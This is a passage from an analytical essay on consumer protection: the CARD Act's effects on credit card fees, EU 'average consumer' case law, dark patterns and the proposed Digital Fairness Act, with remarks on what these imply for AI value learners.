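|---|---|---|
| Fall in fees, as a share of balances | 5.3 points | 0.5 points |
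| Yearly saving per account | $57.69 | $7.59 |
| Share of all borrowing | 23% | 77% |

Weighting the two groups by their borrowing gives the overall saving:

(0.23 × 5.3) + (0.77 × 0.5) = 1.6% of balances.

Americans owed $744 billion on credit cards in early 2010, so the researchers estimated the national saving at $11.9 billion a year. The 5.3-point figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 10.3.

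Over-limit fees accounted for 3.3 of the 5.3 points. Banks mostly went on letting customers exceed their limits but stopped charging for it. Late fees accounted for another 1.5 points, as the usual fee fell from $40 to $25. Banks soon recovered part of that loss, because they could charge $35 to customers who paid late twice within six months.

The banks' main lobby group argued that the Act had pushed up interest rates and made credit harder to get. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of either. Their best estimate is that banks recovered none of the lost fees through interest. They also detected no fall in credit limits or borrowing and no rise in other fees. But they could not rule out that banks had recovered as much as 61% of the lost fees through interest, and their data ended less than two years after the main rules began.

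### Why banks may not recover a lost fee

One would expect a bank that loses a fee to raise some other price. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a limit on fees can lower the total cost of borrowing only if competition is weak and customers overlook at least part of the fees.

Suppose that lending $100 for a year costs a bank $20, including bad debts, and that a new law cuts its fees from $10 to $4. Customers borrow 60 − 2P units of $100, where P is the price they notice, in dollars per $100. If they overlook fees, P is the interest i alone. A bank with no competitors then chooses i to maximise

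(i + fee − 20)(60 − 2i),

which gives i = 25 − fee/2. If customers notice fees, P is interest plus fees, and the bank does best with a total of $25 however it divides the charge. If banks compete until they make no profit, the total is $20.

| Market | Interest before and after | Total price before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No competition, fees overlooked | $20, then $23 | $30, then $27 |
| No competition, fees noticed | $15, then $21 | $25, then $25 |
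| Full competition | $10, then $16 | $20, then $20 |

Customers save only in the first market, and even there the bank recovers half of the lost fee. When customers overlook a fee, losing it affects the bank just as a rise in its costs would, so the amount it recovers depends on how far banks pass on higher costs. The bank would recover almost nothing only if interest rates barely responded to costs. Some evidence supports this. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, cites a 1991 study by Lawrence Ausubel in which banks passed on little of the change in their own borrowing costs. Recovering half would also fit the data, since it is below 61%.

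Competition seems to have been weak. Even during the financial crisis, and after losses on bad debts, banks made a profit equal to 7.9% of balances on customers with credit scores below 620.

### The 36-month notice

The new notice on monthly statements had far less effect than the fee limits. At the average interest rate of 16.5%, a customer who pays a typical minimum of 2% of her balance each month needs 83 months to clear it. Paying a little under 4% would clear it in 36 months. After banks began printing the 36-month payment amount, the share of customers paying about that amount rose 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 5.3%. No such change occurred on business cards, whose statements lacked the notice.

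Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether these customers had previously paid more or less. The typical account was already on course to clear its balance in 15 months, so the notice may have led some people to pay more slowly. To estimate the largest possible benefit, they assumed that everyone who switched had been paying nothing. Each person would then save about $24 a year, for a national total of $57 million, less than 0.5% of the estimated saving from the fee limits. Many customers may never have seen the notice, since those who banked online often had to open the full statement to find it.

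### Evidence that some borrowers lost

Before the Act, a bank could offer a low rate and raise it for customers who turned out to be risky. Nelson, using data on about 90% of card balances, finds that roughly half of the accounts with debt had such an increase each year before the Act, and hardly any did afterwards. A credit score 10 points lower used to add about 0.3 percentage points to a customer's rate, whether the score was lower when she opened the account or fell later. After the Act, it still added 0.26 percentage points if the score was lower at opening, but only 0.07 if it fell later.

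Banks therefore had to charge safe and risky customers more similar rates. Suppose half of a bank's customers cost it $10 per $100 lent and the other half cost $30. If the bank must charge them all the same price, it needs $20 to break even. But if the safe customers will pay no more than $18, they leave and the price has to rise to $30 for those who remain, a process economists call unravelling.

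Nelson fitted a model of the market to data from before the Act, then added the Act's limits. In the model, prices rose above what over 30% of the safest subprime borrowers were willing to pay. But the average price that borrowers paid fell, and consumers gained overall, by about $600 each over a lifetime for those with subprime scores and more than $1,000 for others. Some of the gain came from banks' profits, and the rest came from insurance, because borrowers could keep a good rate if their finances got worse.

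These gains depend on weak competition. When Nelson removed banks' profit margins from the model, the market collapsed and consumers lost between $100 and $600 each. *Dynamic Pricing of Credit Cards and the Effects of Regulation*, by Hong, Hunt and Serfes, models competing lenders and also concludes that limits on raising rates leave consumers worse off.

The Act may also have weakened competition for new customers. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Does Price Regulation Affect Competition?*, Dou, Li and Ronen (2019) studied more than 800,000 card offers that the six largest issuers mailed to consumers between 2001 and 2016, again using business cards for comparison. Before the Act, when rivals changed their offered rates by one percentage point, an issuer moved its own by about 0.43 points in the same direction the next year. Afterwards, issuers hardly responded, mainly because they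 stopped following cuts. A bank that matched a low rate could no longer count on raising it later. The researchers estimate that this made offered rates about 1.3 points higher than they would have been.

Researchers disagree about whether banks also cut back on lending. Agarwal and colleagues report that Vikram Jambulapati and Joanna Stavins, in a paper for the Boston Federal Reserve, found no evidence that banks closed accounts or raised rates in anticipation of the Act. Dou and colleagues, however, list that paper among several suggesting that the Act may have limited credit. Han, Keys and Li compared card offers with offers of other financial products and concluded that banks had partly withdrawn from subprime borrowers. The recession makes these findings hard to interpret, because banks would have cut risky lending anyway.

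Most of the evidence on prices is compatible. Agarwal and colleagues measured what cardholders paid up to 2011, mostly on accounts they already had, while Dou and colleagues studied offers to new customers over a longer period. Nelson's model shows how the average price can fall while some prices rise, because people who face the higher prices stop borrowing and drop out of the average. A new subprime customer who pays 1.3 points more in interest and 5.3 points less in fees still pays less overall. A new customer with a high credit score, whose fees fell by only 0.5 points, pays more overall if she carries a balance. It is less clear how many people could no longer get a card.

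### Did borrowers make mistakes?

The $11.9 billion saving doesn't measure mistakes, because a limit on prices can save money even for customers who understand everything if sellers have enough market power. The borrowers in Nelson's main model know how banks will treat them and have accurate expectations about their own future risk, yet they gain from the Act. Nelson also tried adding some borrowers who did not realise, until they opened their first card, that banks could raise rates. Among people with middling credit scores, these borrowers gained $1,776 and the others gained $1,589, so only the extra $187 is related to error in this model.

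Customers' response to lower late fees is better evidence of mistakes. They did not pay late more often when the fee fell from $40 to $25, as would be expected if they had been weighing the fee against the trouble of paying on time. Forgetful customers would behave this way, but so would customers who had no money. Nelson also mentions research by Agarwal, Driscoll and others on how cardholders learn over time to avoid apparent mistakes, which suggests some fees were unwelcome surprises.

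Another test is whether people borrowed more once fees fell. For customers with credit scores below 660, fees and interest together dropped from about 34% of balances to 29%, which should have made anyone who noticed more willing to borrow. Agarwal and colleagues found no detectable increase in borrowing and take this as a sign that customers had overlooked the fees. But their estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter, because its margin of error includes a rise of about 26%.

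The consent rule might have produced better evidence, because a customer who agrees to an over-limit fee presumably wants to be able to exceed her limit. But banks let many customers exceed their limits without a fee, so those customers had little reason to agree to one.

The two main studies interpret similar behaviour differently. Nelson finds that customers with middling or high scores usually faced steep increases in charges after going over their limits, yet earned the banks slightly higher returns over the next year than customers who had stayed within theirs. Nelson infers that these customers are less sensitive to price and have a strong demand for credit. Agarwal and colleagues take insensitivity to fees to mean that people don't notice the fees. Nelson's interpretation places the insensitivity in the reward function, while theirs places it in the planner. Account records fit both,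 so a value learner would need other evidence, such as whether customers knew about the fee before they went over the limit.

### Late fees and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Act requires late fees to be "reasonable and proportional", and regulators decide what that means in dollars. Since 2011 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the financial crisis, has made that decision. By 2024 the fee had risen to about $32. The CFPB's *Credit Card Penalty Fees (Regulation Z)* (2024) set $8 as the most that issuers with a million or more accounts could charge without having to justify it.

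A court blocked the rule that year, according to EMARKETER's *CFPB takes first step at reopening credit card late fee rulemaking*. Under the Trump administration the agency stopped defending it, and in April 2025 a federal court in Texas cancelled the rule at the request of both sides, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*. The "reasonable and proportional" standard applies to the bank's fee, and forgetting a payment is the same mistake whether the fee is $8 or $32, so a value learner should not read these reversals as changing judgments of people who pay late.

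The agency returned to late fees in July 2026, when it prepared to ask card issuers about them. Berry (2026), in *CFPB, in major turnabout, to revisit credit-card late fees*, called this a surprise because the agency had sided with the banks a year earlier. Such a request is often the first formal step towards a new rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB signals it may revisit credit card late fee regulation* (2026), but the draft sent to the White House for review was not public, so it was unclear whether the agency wanted lower fees.

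The agency's powers are also in dispute. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Rewrite CFPB Supervision and Enforcement Rules* (2026) reported in September that House Republicans had introduced a bill to change how the agency is funded and how it makes and enforces rules. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and Democrats will then control both houses.

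## The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer in EU law

The CARD Act regulates particular charges on one product, whereas EU law on advertising and selling applies a general test to almost everything a trader does. The test is how a practice is likely to affect the "average consumer", an imagined person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A practice is unfair if it would lead this person to buy something she would otherwise have refused. A practice that would mislead only less careful people is usually allowed.

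The average consumer test grew out of trade policy. In *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) trace it to a 1979 case in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, preferred informing consumers to banning traders' practices. A country that bans a label because some shoppers misread it may also keep out goods that its neighbours allow. The judges therefore had a reason to limit how gullible each country could assume shoppers to be.

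### A box of eggs

The German company Gut Springenheide sold eggs in packs that read "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs". A slip of paper inside praised the feed's effect on the eggs. According to the company, the six cereals made up 60% of the feed. In 1989 the local food office ordered the company to remove the description and the slip, and a year later it fined the company's director.

Whether the pack was misleading depends on who is reading it. The table gives three possible readers.

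| Imagined reader | What she takes the pack to mean | Is she misled? |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at it and trusts it | The hens eat only these six grains, so the eggs are special | Yes |
| Considers what it actually claims | The feed includes six grains, in unstated proportions | No |
| Doesn't care what hens eat | Ten fresh eggs | Not in any way that affects her purchase |

The German appeal court had someone like the first reader in mind when it held that the pack would mislead a significant proportion of consumers. The company objected that the court had no expert evidence of this. *Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice* criticises German courts of the time for portraying shoppers as helpless and immature when real Germans were neither.

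Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice whether judges should rely on the expectations of actual shoppers or those of an idealised buyer. If actual shoppers were the test, it also wanted to know whether judges should consult informed or casual ones, and how many had to be misled. In *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1998), usually known as *Gut Springenheide*, the Court of Justice told national judges to use the presumed expectations of the average consumer. It did not decide whether the egg label was misleading, so a judge could still think that even a careful shopper would take "six-grain" to describe the whole feed.

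In 2005 the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive made the average consumer the benchmark for misleading and aggressive selling throughout the EU. Courts have since used the same benchmark in other fields, for example to decide whether a contract term is clear enough. Luzak (2020) criticizes this spread in *The Steady Creep of an Average*.

### Judges and opinion polls

The directive's preamble states that the average consumer test is not a statistical one. National judges must use their own judgement to work out the average consumer's typical reaction. The Max-EuP encyclopedia entry *Commercial Practices, Misleading* accordingly describes a "normative consumer model". In *Gut Springenheide*, the judges pointed out that they had settled several earlier cases without an expert's report or a poll. A national court that finds a case particularly difficult may order a poll, and its own national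 law determines what percentage of misled consumers justifies a ban.

Suppose a poll found that 40% of shoppers thought the hens ate only the six grains. One judge could treat this as proof that the pack is misleading. Another could accept the figure but find that those shoppers had not paid reasonable attention. If a value learner inferred from the second verdict that few people had made a mistake, it would be wrong about two shoppers in five. It could also be wrong to infer from a ban that people were deceived, because a court may ban an advertisement as likely to deceive without finding that it has deceived anyone.

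One of the earlier cases comes closer to testing for choice errors. A dealer advertised imported cars as new. Nobody had driven them, but they had already been registered, solely for import. The advertisement could be misleading if it concealed the registration and if knowing about it would have put off a significant number of buyers. The claim that the cars were cheaper was misleading only if many buyers did not know that the cars came with fewer accessories. So a court has to consider what buyers knew and what they would have done if they had known the missing fact.

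The 2005 directive kept part of this approach. As Hinrichs and De Hert explain, it bans false information only if the information is also likely to cause the consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. But this test again uses an imagined consumer, so its result may not hold for the people who bought the product.

The United States has a similar test, but it counts more misreadings as reasonable. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, on a point that matters to their choice. A reading can be reasonable even if most people do not share it. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. The egg pack would therefore be easier to challenge in America, since a court would not have to choose between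 the first two readers in the table.

### Mistakes that careful people avoid

Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, points to a passage in which the Court of Justice accepts that a practice may escape prohibition if it would mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer". A man might read the slip in the egg box and keep buying the eggs because he thinks they will cure his arthritis. His error is plainer than that of the shopper who misjudged the feed, because the eggs can't cure him. But the average consumer would not have drawn his conclusion, so the test doesn't protect him.

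Some reasons for leaving a consumer unprotected when he misunderstands a product description concern who should bear the consequences of his mistake, rather than whether he chose well. Two of the Court's advisers, Advocates General Geelhoed and Trstenjak, have linked the high standard to consumers' own responsibility to inform themselves. Banning the description would also take it away from shoppers who understand it and find it useful.

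This skews the legal record as a source of labels. Under the main test, courts condemn only practices that would cause a fairly careful person to make a mistake. Errors that only trusting or inattentive people make are mostly absent from the record, or they appear in cases that the trader won. A value learner trained on the verdicts would therefore learn least about trusting or inattentive people, who most often need its help.

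### Who counts as vulnerable

Article 5(3) of the directive makes an exception for practices that are likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group of people who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this effect, the court must consider an average member of that group instead of the average consumer. Credulity, which the main test disregards, can therefore count if the credulous form a recognisable group. The exception might have protected the man with arthritis if the company had advertised its eggs as a remedy to people in chronic pain.

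This exception only replaces one imagined person with another, whereas capacity rules concern the actual person who signed. It also has the same problem as age limits. A retired accountant of 80 may be harder to fool than a man of 40 whose wife died last week, but only the accountant belongs to a group that the article names.

Many scholars therefore argue that vulnerability comes from circumstances and can affect anyone. Hinrichs and De Hert cite work by Natali Helberger and others on digital markets, where a company can design its interface to detect a weakness, make it worse or create it. DSA Observatory (2026) proposes that exploiting such a weakness should count as a breach of the trader's professional duty of care. In its checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC, Europe's main consumer lobby, asks lawmakers to redefine the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential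 vulnerability online.

Simple arithmetic shows why a list of circumstances soon covers a large part of the population. Suppose that bereavement, serious illness, divorce, job loss and problem debt each affect one adult in ten at any time, independently of each other. The share of adults with at least one of them is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

These rates are invented, and such troubles tend to come together, which would lower the total. A longer list would raise it.

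The difference between categories and circumstances matters for a value learner because it affects when a person's planner is flawed. If old age makes someone choose badly, her planner is flawed whenever she shops. If the cause is grief after her husband's death, the same planner may work well in March and badly in April, and the learner should give more weight to what she bought in March. To do that, it would need the date of his death, and most people would not want a shopping assistant to infer such a thing from their purchases.

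### Compass Banca and cognitive biases

When customers took out a personal loan from the Italian bank Compass Banca, the bank also offered them insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. The bank said it had made clear that the insurance was optional. Italy's competition authority thought most customers saw the two as a single package. It attributed this to framing, the effect of an offer's presentation on people's choices, and wanted customers to have seven days between signing the two contracts. The bank offered other changes instead. In November 2019 the authority found the practice aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million.

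The bank's appeal reached the Italian Council of State, which asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer was still *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory, and, if so, whether the concept should change in light of research on the limits of human reasoning. Advocate General Emiliou advised that the average consumer had never been perfectly rational, since there would be no need to protect consumers' decisions from distortion if they always acted rationally.

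In its judgment of November 2024 the Court reached a similar result without the economic terms, by looking at each part of the definition. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a post on a consumer law blog, explains the reasoning. Being "reasonably well-informed" means knowing what anyone can be presumed to know, but not the details of a particular deal, so a trader who keeps quiet about them can't argue that the customer should have found out. Someone who is only "reasonably" observant and circumspect can still have cognitive biases. The Court cited its earlier decisions, which accepted that people pay more attention to some goods than to others and may not follow the technical details of an offer.

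But a court may condemn a practice that could trigger a bias only if it is "duly established" that, in the specific situation, the practice would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably careful person. This is in tension with *Gut Springenheide*, which lets a judge presume without a poll that shoppers read labels carefully. To find that a bias would distort their behaviour, the judge apparently needs something more specific than general research.

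The Court held that the bank's practice of offering a loan and insurance together is not unfair in all circumstances. The practice is also not aggressive in itself, because it need not involve pressure. It could still be misleading if it led customers to think that they could not have the loan without the insurance. The national court would have to decide, bearing in mind that people who apply for loans are normally in need, that the contracts were complex, and that customers had little time.

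The bank's sales figures would count all the customers who bought the policy alike, though they probably bought it for different reasons. One believed it was compulsory and would otherwise have refused it, so buying it was a mistake by her own standards. Another wanted the cover. A third knew it was optional and signed because the form was in front of her. Her signature doesn't show whether she wanted the insurance slightly or just went along with the process.

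The seven-day gap would have partly separated them. A customer who comes back a week later to buy insurance presumably wants it, but one who stays away may not want it or may never get round to buying it, as in the Deakin experiment. The Court allowed authorities to order such a gap once they have found a particular trader's practice unfair, if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. They may not impose it on traders in general as a precaution.

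Commentators disagree about how much the judgment changed. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, reads it as allowing courts to build biases into their model of the average consumer, which would change that model. Hinrichs and De Hert see a cautious adjustment with a high threshold, and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently. *Who is the average consumer?* argues that better evidence about behaviour could not settle the matter, because judges who define the average consumer are deciding how much protection people ought to have.

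### Article 5(3) of the Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. Most of its new rules concern online selling. The Commission had earlier asked whether the definition of the consumer should change. According to Conventus Law, the Dutch consumer authority wanted the law to recognise that people have limited time and rely on mental shortcuts. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a report to which Apple, Temu, TikTok and others contributed support or input, found no need to revise the benchmark and suggested writing the recent case law into the preamble instead.

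The average-consumer test seems to survive in the European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). According to its opening memorandum, the proposal keeps the substance of the general ban on unfair practices and of the rules on misleading and aggressive ones, with the same level of protection. The proposal changes the exception for vulnerable people in Article 5(3). EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares the old version with the new one, which refers to "disability, age, credulity, or any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

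The added words come from Article 9(c) of the existing directive, on traders who knowingly exploit a customer's misfortune. There they help a court decide whether a trader behaved aggressively. In Article 5(3) they would help the court decide whose point of view to take, even when the case concerns a misleading advertisement. The man whose wife died last week could then qualify as vulnerable. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the change as recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances.

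The change falls well short of what BEUC wanted. A misfortune has to be grave, so tiredness or a bad day at work would presumably not count. If the current conditions also carry over, the bereaved would have to form a clearly identifiable group whose reaction the trader could foresee. A shop selling headphones could argue that these conditions were not met, but an undertaker would struggle to do so. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

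For a value learner, impaired judgement is a more useful trigger than age because it refers directly to a fault in the planner, but it is much harder to observe. A widow who orders the most expensive coffin may be too distressed to compare prices, or she may want to honour her husband and care less about money than she did a month ago. Her bereavement has the required gravity in either case. Being short of money raises the same difficulty. The payday borrowers in Indiana presumably needed money, as the Court of Justice assumes loan applicants normally do, but on average they predicted their future borrowing almost correctly.

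## Rules against manipulative interface design

Judges who apply the average-consumer test have to imagine how a shopper would react to a sales practice. An online company can find out by showing different customers different versions of a page and counting the clicks. It may use the results to make its site easier to use, or to pick the version that gets the most people to accept something they would otherwise refuse.

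Designs of the second kind are called dark patterns, a term the designer Harry Brignull coined in 2010. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) includes in its definition interfaces that "make it difficult for users to express their actual preferences". Choices made through such interfaces are likely to be bad data for a value learner.

### How dark patterns work

Dark patterns work through several mechanisms, of which five are especially common:

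- **Hidden costs.** A ticket site reveals a compulsory fee on the last page, after the buyer has chosen her seats and typed in her details.
- **Obstruction.** Joining takes one click, but leaving takes a phone call.
- **Nagging.** An app keeps asking for a permission that the user has already refused.
- **False urgency.** A shop claims that only two are left when its warehouse is full, or displays a countdown timer that restarts when the page reloads.
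- **Preselection.** The box for travel insurance is already ticked.

A single design can combine several of these. In the invented example below, a woman wants to cancel a fitness app that costs $10 a month. She signed up for a year with one click.

| Screen | What she finds | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No cancel button. The link is under "Manage benefits" | Obstruction |
| 2 | "Are you sure?", with a large button for staying and a small grey link for leaving | Obstruction |
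| 3 | A half-price offer with a ten-minute timer, though the offer never ends | False urgency |
| 4 | A box, already ticked, that pauses the plan for a month instead of ending it | Preselection |
| 5 | The first mention of a $15 fee for leaving before the year is up | Hidden cost |
| 6 | "Are you sure?" again | Nagging |

If 90% of the people who want to leave get past each screen, the share who manage to cancel is

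0.9⁶ = 53%.

The app keeps almost half of the customers who had decided to go, although no single screen stops more than one in ten.

Not every customer who fails to cancel has made a mistake. A customer who overlooks a ticked box on the fourth screen of the cancellation process, and wrongly believes she has cancelled, has made one. But obstruction and hidden costs can also trap customers who reason well. If a customer has one month left on her contract, and staying costs $10 while leaving costs $15, she is right to stay once she learns about the fee.

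### The identity-theft experiments

Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns on large samples of Americans. Deceptive Design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined* explains that participants thought they were taking a survey about privacy, but most of the questions were decoys. Near the end, the survey offered them a data protection and identity-theft plan that was free at first and then billed monthly. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake. The researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception afterwards.

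Participants saw one of three designs, chosen at random. The control version let people accept or decline. The mild version labelled acceptance as recommended, replaced "decline" with "other options", and asked anyone who still declined for a reason. The aggressive version added pages about identity theft that people had to wait through, followed by a confusingly worded final question.

Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator. The last column below is calculated from the first column of figures.

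| Design | Accepted | Accepted, counting people who quit the survey as refusals | Acceptors who would have refused the control version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% | |
| Mild | 26% | 25% | At least 58% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% | At least 74% |

People who saw the dark patterns were about as likely to accept the offer at $8.99 a month as at $2.99. Only the aggressive design made people angry, so a company that cares about its reputation might do best with the mild one.

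Less educated people were more likely to give in to the mild design. Other researchers have found no link between education and the ability to spot dark patterns, although someone who spots one can still be too tired to resist it.

A second experiment tested the techniques separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal raised acceptance the most. Messages telling people to act now did not raise it, so false urgency may be less effective than its popularity with online shops suggests, at least for a product like this one.

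### What the experiments show about mistakes

Most of the evidence on other consumer rules compares people who differ in what they want or can afford. In this experiment, people were randomly assigned to one of three designs offering the same plan, so the three groups should have wanted it equally on average. Since 42% accepted under one design and 11% under another, at least 31% of people would have answered differently if they had seen the other design.

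If such a person has a settled preference about the plan, one of her two answers must be wrong. The error rates of the two designs therefore add up to at least 31%:

(errors under control) + (errors under aggressive) ≥ 31%.

At least one of the designs leads 15.5% or more of people to the wrong answer. This is unusually direct evidence of choice error because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of identity-theft plans.

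The experiment can't show which design caused the mistakes. The obvious reading is that the control group's answers were right and the aggressive design misled people. But a seller of these plans could reply that people put off protecting themselves and the extra pages finally made them think about it, in which case the mistakes were in the control group. The arithmetic resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result on regret, where a policy loses on one reward function whatever it gains on the opposite one.

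People who were thinking carefully should have cared whether the plan cost three times as much, so the indifference to price makes the seller's reading less plausible. A trick question is also hard to defend as an aid to reflection. But both arguments depend on a judgment about what counts as good thinking. A third possibility is that many people had no settled preference and made one up on the spot, in which case neither answer was an error.

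Researchers can get round this problem by giving participants a goal. If participants are asked to refuse every optional charge, any acceptance is a mistake by definition. Such a study would also help to test the argument, made by sceptics of regulation, that consumers who care enough will protect themselves. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues discuss this argument in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*. A participant who tries to refuse and still fails is evidence against it.

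Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) studied volunteers' real browsing with a browser extension that randomly varied the banners asking for consent to cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. Hiding the options behind an extra click raised consent most, while purely visual tricks had smaller effects. Even without any dark pattern, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Some presumably didn't mind, and others may have been in a hurry to get to the article, which a plain banner doesn't change.

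Neutral designs are rare outside experiments. A study that the European Commission published in 2022 found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers, according to BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026). One dark pattern on a site may not affect every choice people make there. Still, a value learner trained on online purchases would learn mostly from sites where somebody had tried to influence people's choices.

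### American cases and the click-to-cancel rule

The United States has no general statute on dark patterns. The Federal Trade Commission relies on its older powers against unfair and deceptive practices and on a 2010 law about online subscriptions. In September 2022 its staff published a report, *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, which warned companies about disguised advertisements, buried fees, hard-to-cancel subscriptions and designs that trick people into sharing data.

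Three months later Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The agency had accused it of arranging buttons so confusingly that players bought items with a single press while trying to wake the game from sleep mode or preview an item. Pressing the wrong button is about as clear a mistake as any in consumer law. But the case also covered purchases that children made without their parents' permission, and many of those children got what they wanted.

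The agency's case against Amazon concerned Prime, a subscription for faster delivery and other benefits. Its 2023 complaint described a cancellation process of four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, which Amazon called "Iliad", the title of Homer's poem about a long war. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds.

Under the settlement, customers qualified for an automatic refund if they had joined through one of the disputed screens and then used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. The usage limit is close to a test of preference. Low use is reasonable evidence that someone didn't want a subscription, but it isn't proof. One customer might keep Prime for the one week in December when he needs it, and another who joined by accident might use it often because she is paying for it anyway.

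Individual cases bind only the companies involved, so in October 2024 the agency adopted a general rule, known as click-to-cancel, that would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to apply. The judges held that the agency had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits that Congress requires for rules with large economic effects. They did not decide whether people who fail to cancel want to stay, so a value learner should not treat the ruling as evidence of what subscribers want.

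City rules and individual lawsuits have filled some of the gap. New York City's rule has been in force since 1 October 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint against the company Genesis Tech the same year.

### From Article 25 to the Digital Fairness Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but the ban has large gaps. A platform is a service, such as a social network or marketplace, that publishes what its users post, so the ban does not cover a shop that sells only its own goods. It also excludes any practice that falls under the EU's data protection law or its 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. That directive applies to almost everything a trader does to sell to consumers, so Article 25 rarely applies to shopping.

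Traders not covered by Article 25 still had to obey the 2005 directive, but it was written before most of these designs existed. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) notes that the preamble to the Digital Services Act mentions dark patterns by name, but that EU law had no official definition of them that applied beyond platforms.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would close the gap. Article 10 would prohibit every trader with an online interface from designing it in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the wording closely follows Article 25 and that the main change is who must obey it.

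A blacklist in an annex would ban certain designs in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) lists ten, including fake notifications, false claims of low stock, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. An authority would not have to show that a blacklisted design changed anyone's behaviour, which avoids the difficulty of proof that the *Compass Banca* judgment created for cognitive biases.

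The Commission could add to or change the blacklist through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. This could matter a great deal because designers invent new tricks faster than the EU legislates. But the EU treaties allow Parliament and the Council to delegate only the non-essential parts of a law, and opponents may argue that deciding what is always forbidden is essential. Article 29 would separately ban conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the Act's digital rules.

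Other articles deal with particular products:

- A free trial could not become a paid subscription unless the customer actively agreed. Subscribers would get reminders before renewal and could cancel online in a few clicks.
- Users could switch off features that encourage compulsive use.
- Games would have to disclose the odds in paid loot boxes, which contain random prizes. Minors could not buy them, and adults could disable them.
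- Prices in a game's own currency would have to appear in real money as well.

An off switch for a video feed could produce good evidence about mistakes. Someone who turns the feed off at noon because she knows she would otherwise watch until two in the morning shows the company which of her choices she distrusts. Payday borrowers in Indiana showed similar distrust when they valued an incentive not to borrow. Leaving the feed on is weaker evidence, because some people may never have found the switch.

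In large cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. National authorities would have lower limits, but their maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected. If a company sells €10 billion worldwide, including €2 billion in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million, and the maximum national fine would have to be at least €80 million.

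None of this is yet law, and as drafted the rules would apply only 12 months after the Act enters into force.

### Supporters and critics

The European Commission expects the Act to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, or about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million consumers. These savings, like those from the CARD Act, don't measure consumers' mistakes.

BEUC, the consumer lobby, supports the proposal as a way to give people back control of their time and money. Researchers commenting in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) also consider it an important update, provided that authorities enforce it consistently. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power to extend the blacklist but object that the power covers only digital practices. They want the Commission to be able to update the whole list, because the Act would also replace the rules for shops and doorstep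 sellers.

Technology companies argue that existing law is enough. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok all said so in the public consultation, and concedes that the argument has "surface appeal" because some of the rules do overlap. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, a statement from the industry association CCIA Europe, Peters (2026) adds that several authorities would police the same conduct. Svenskt Näringsliv, which represents Swedish employers, points out in *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape* that the Act would bind any business that sells to consumers online, however small, and not only the large companies whose designs prompted it.

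Others think the proposal is too weak. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, complains that it is too lenient on addictive design, personalised advertising and unwanted emails. The drafting history lends some support to this criticism. The Commission's own impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, which the proposal leaves out. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the new rules could end up like cookie banners, which people click away without reading.

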